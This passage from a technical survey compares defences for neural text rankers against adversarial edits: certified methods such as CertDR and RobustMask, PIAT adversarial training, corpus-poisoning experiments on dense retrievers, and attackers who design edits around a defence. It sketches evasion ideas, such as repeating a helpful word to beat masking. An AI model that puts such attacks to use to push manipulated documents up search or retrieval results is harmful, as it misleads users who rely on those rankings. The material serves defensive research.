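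Wu and colleagues also report that PRADA's success rate fell from 96.7% to 40.0% on documents and from 91.4% to 57.4% on passages. The lower figures cover only lists that CertDR had certified, about six queries for documents and 30 for passages. Any rise in rank counts as a success, so these results don't contradict the certificates, which only guarantee that documents stay out of the top K. According to RobustMask's introduction, the method cut PRADA's success rate from 57.4% to 16.7%. The 57.4% matches CertDR's result on passages, but the 16.7% appears in neither of RobustMask's tables of attack results.

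### Edits outside the guarantees

RobustMask sets its 58% of certified queries beside CertDR's 9.5%, but the two guarantees cover different edits.

| Edit | RobustMask | CertDR |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a few words with any others | Covered, up to R words | Only if all are listed synonyms |
| Replacing every word with a listed synonym | Only if R is the whole length | Covered |
| Misspelling a word | Covered, as one changed word | Only if the misspelling is listed |
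| Inserting or deleting words | Not covered in general | Not covered |

The first column describes the guarantee with β set to 1. CertDR's weakness is that its guarantee holds only if the attacker keeps to the defender's synonym list. Chiang and Lee found that most words in such lists are not true synonyms, but this matters less here because a longer list covers more attacks. However, a longer list also makes high overlaps harder to achieve.

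Many newer attacks, including IDEM, EMPRA and the one in *Led to Mislead*, insert whole sentences. Neither guarantee was designed for such edits.

*CERT-ED* (2024), a defence for text classifiers, suggests a way to cover insertions and deletions. It deletes random tokens and closes the gaps instead of masking the tokens. If an attacker turns "A B C" into "X A B C", every copy in which the method deletes X is also a possible copy of the original. With masking, a blank would remain in place of X and shift the other words. CERT-ED can therefore certify a classifier's decision against a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, and it puts confidence bounds on its sampled scores. A ranking version would still have to bound the gap between two documents' scores.

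### Training on attacked documents

Adversarial training offers no proof, but the finished ranker needs only one pass per document. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, used PRADA to attack ten documents for each of 100,000 training queries, replacing up to 20 words in each. Their method, PIAT, then minimises

L = λ L_nat + (1 − λ) L_adv.

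L_nat is the usual training loss, which is low when the relevant document outscores the others. L_adv is low when the ranker orders the attacked documents as it ordered the originals, so it requires no relevance labels. The main experiments weight the two losses equally, with λ = 0.5.

One version of L_adv, ListMLE, treats the ranking as a series of random picks in which a document with score s has a weight of e^s. The loss is −log of the probability of picking the documents in their original order. If documents A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, the probability of picking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49, and the loss is 0.72. If an attack raises C's score to 3, the probability falls to 0.03 and the loss rises to 3.5. Training then pushes C's score back down.

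A second version, ListNet, compares the probabilities of the order before and after the attack. Liu and colleagues tested both on 1,000 queries, with nine attacked passages in each list of 100. These are the results for a BERT ranker:

| Training | Attack success | MRR@10, no attack | MRR@10, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 38.3 | 32.3 |
| Random synonym swaps added | 63.2% | 37.1 | 33.2 |
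| Plain adversarial training | 55.1% | 37.4 | 34.5 |
| PIAT with ListNet | 36.1% | 38.9 | 37.3 |
| PIAT with ListMLE | 38.3% | 39.1 | 37.1 |

PIAT reduced the attack success rate by more than half and slightly improved ordinary ranking, while plain adversarial training made it worse. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the large number of unlabelled documents that PIAT can learn from. On the older Conv-KNRM ranker, ListNet lowered the attack success rate from 95.1% to 48.3%.

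These rates count any rise, even of one place. Nine passages in each list were attacked at once, so one could also rise because another fell. Texts written to fool BERT rose even on BM25, which is not a neural ranker, in 56.4% of cases, more often than they did on BERT after plain adversarial training.

Liu and colleagues support PIAT with a theorem about the worst possible word substitution, but training uses only the substitutions that PRADA finds, so the theorem doesn't certify the finished ranker. They tested the ranker on the same kind of attack it was trained on and left other attacks to future work. Detectors trained on one attack largely missed the others, so a ranker's resistance to synonyms may not extend to inserted sentences.

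### Later results on other attacks

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares five kinds of adversarial training. It edited irrelevant passages for the TREC queries and counted an attack as successful only if an edited passage ranked first, a stricter test than PIAT's. For cross-encoders attacked with word swaps, it measured the correlation between training strength and robustness, where 1 would mean that every increase in strength helped. The correlation was 0.53 for the training it calls rudimentary and 0.27 for training on HotFlip's edits, but 0.03 for training on injected content and 0.00 for training on paraphrases. More training on injected content or paraphrases therefore brought no consistent benefit against word swaps, although a correlation doesn't show how large the benefit was in the other cases.

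Adversarial training has so far helped less against corpus poisoning. In a preliminary experiment, *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) created one adversarial document for each of 7,000 relevant MS MARCO documents and trained SimLM, a dense retriever, to treat the adversarial documents as irrelevant. The attack's success rate at reaching first place fell by a relative average of 7.9%, so a rate of 50% would fall to about 46%. NDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, rose by only 0.002 on ordinary rankings. The training set was small, so a larger one might work better.

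The best balance between robustness and ordinary quality may also change during training. In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) adjust the weights of the two goals at every step instead of fixing λ in advance. They report that this improved both together as efficiently as making the model or its training data several times larger. However, their robustness measure combines resistance to attacks with performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, and it is based on how well the retriever separates relevant passages from random ones, so it can't be converted into an attack success rate.

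### Attackers who know the defence

A valid certificate holds whatever the attacker knows, as long as the edit is of the permitted kind. Any other claim of robustness needs a test in which the attacker designs the edit around the defence. The reported experiments with CertDR, PIAT and RobustMask include no such test. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they built new attacked passages for each defended ranker. If they reused passages written against the undefended BERT, PIAT could be less resistant to a fresh attack than the results in the table imply.

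An attacker who knew about RobustMask could optimise the average score over many masked versions of the text instead of the score of the full text or, even more simply, repeat a helpful word. If six of 58 words are visible, a word used once appears in about 10% of the masked versions, while a word used six times appears in 50%. The tests of RobustMask limited such repetition because attackers could change only 5% of the words, or three words in an average passage.

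*SilentRetrieval* did test an attacker who knew the defence, though the defence was only the reordering by a MiniLM cross-encoder mentioned earlier, with no special training. When the attacker added scores from the same family of cross-encoders to the objective, the share of adversarial passages in the top ten rose from 73.2% to 79.4%, reversing just over half of the drop caused by the reordering. The attack took 42 minutes instead of 15, and the text's perplexity rose only from 32.4 to 34.8. A stronger defence that also matched exact words had lowered the share to 67.3%, and the informed attacker raised it only to 71.6%.
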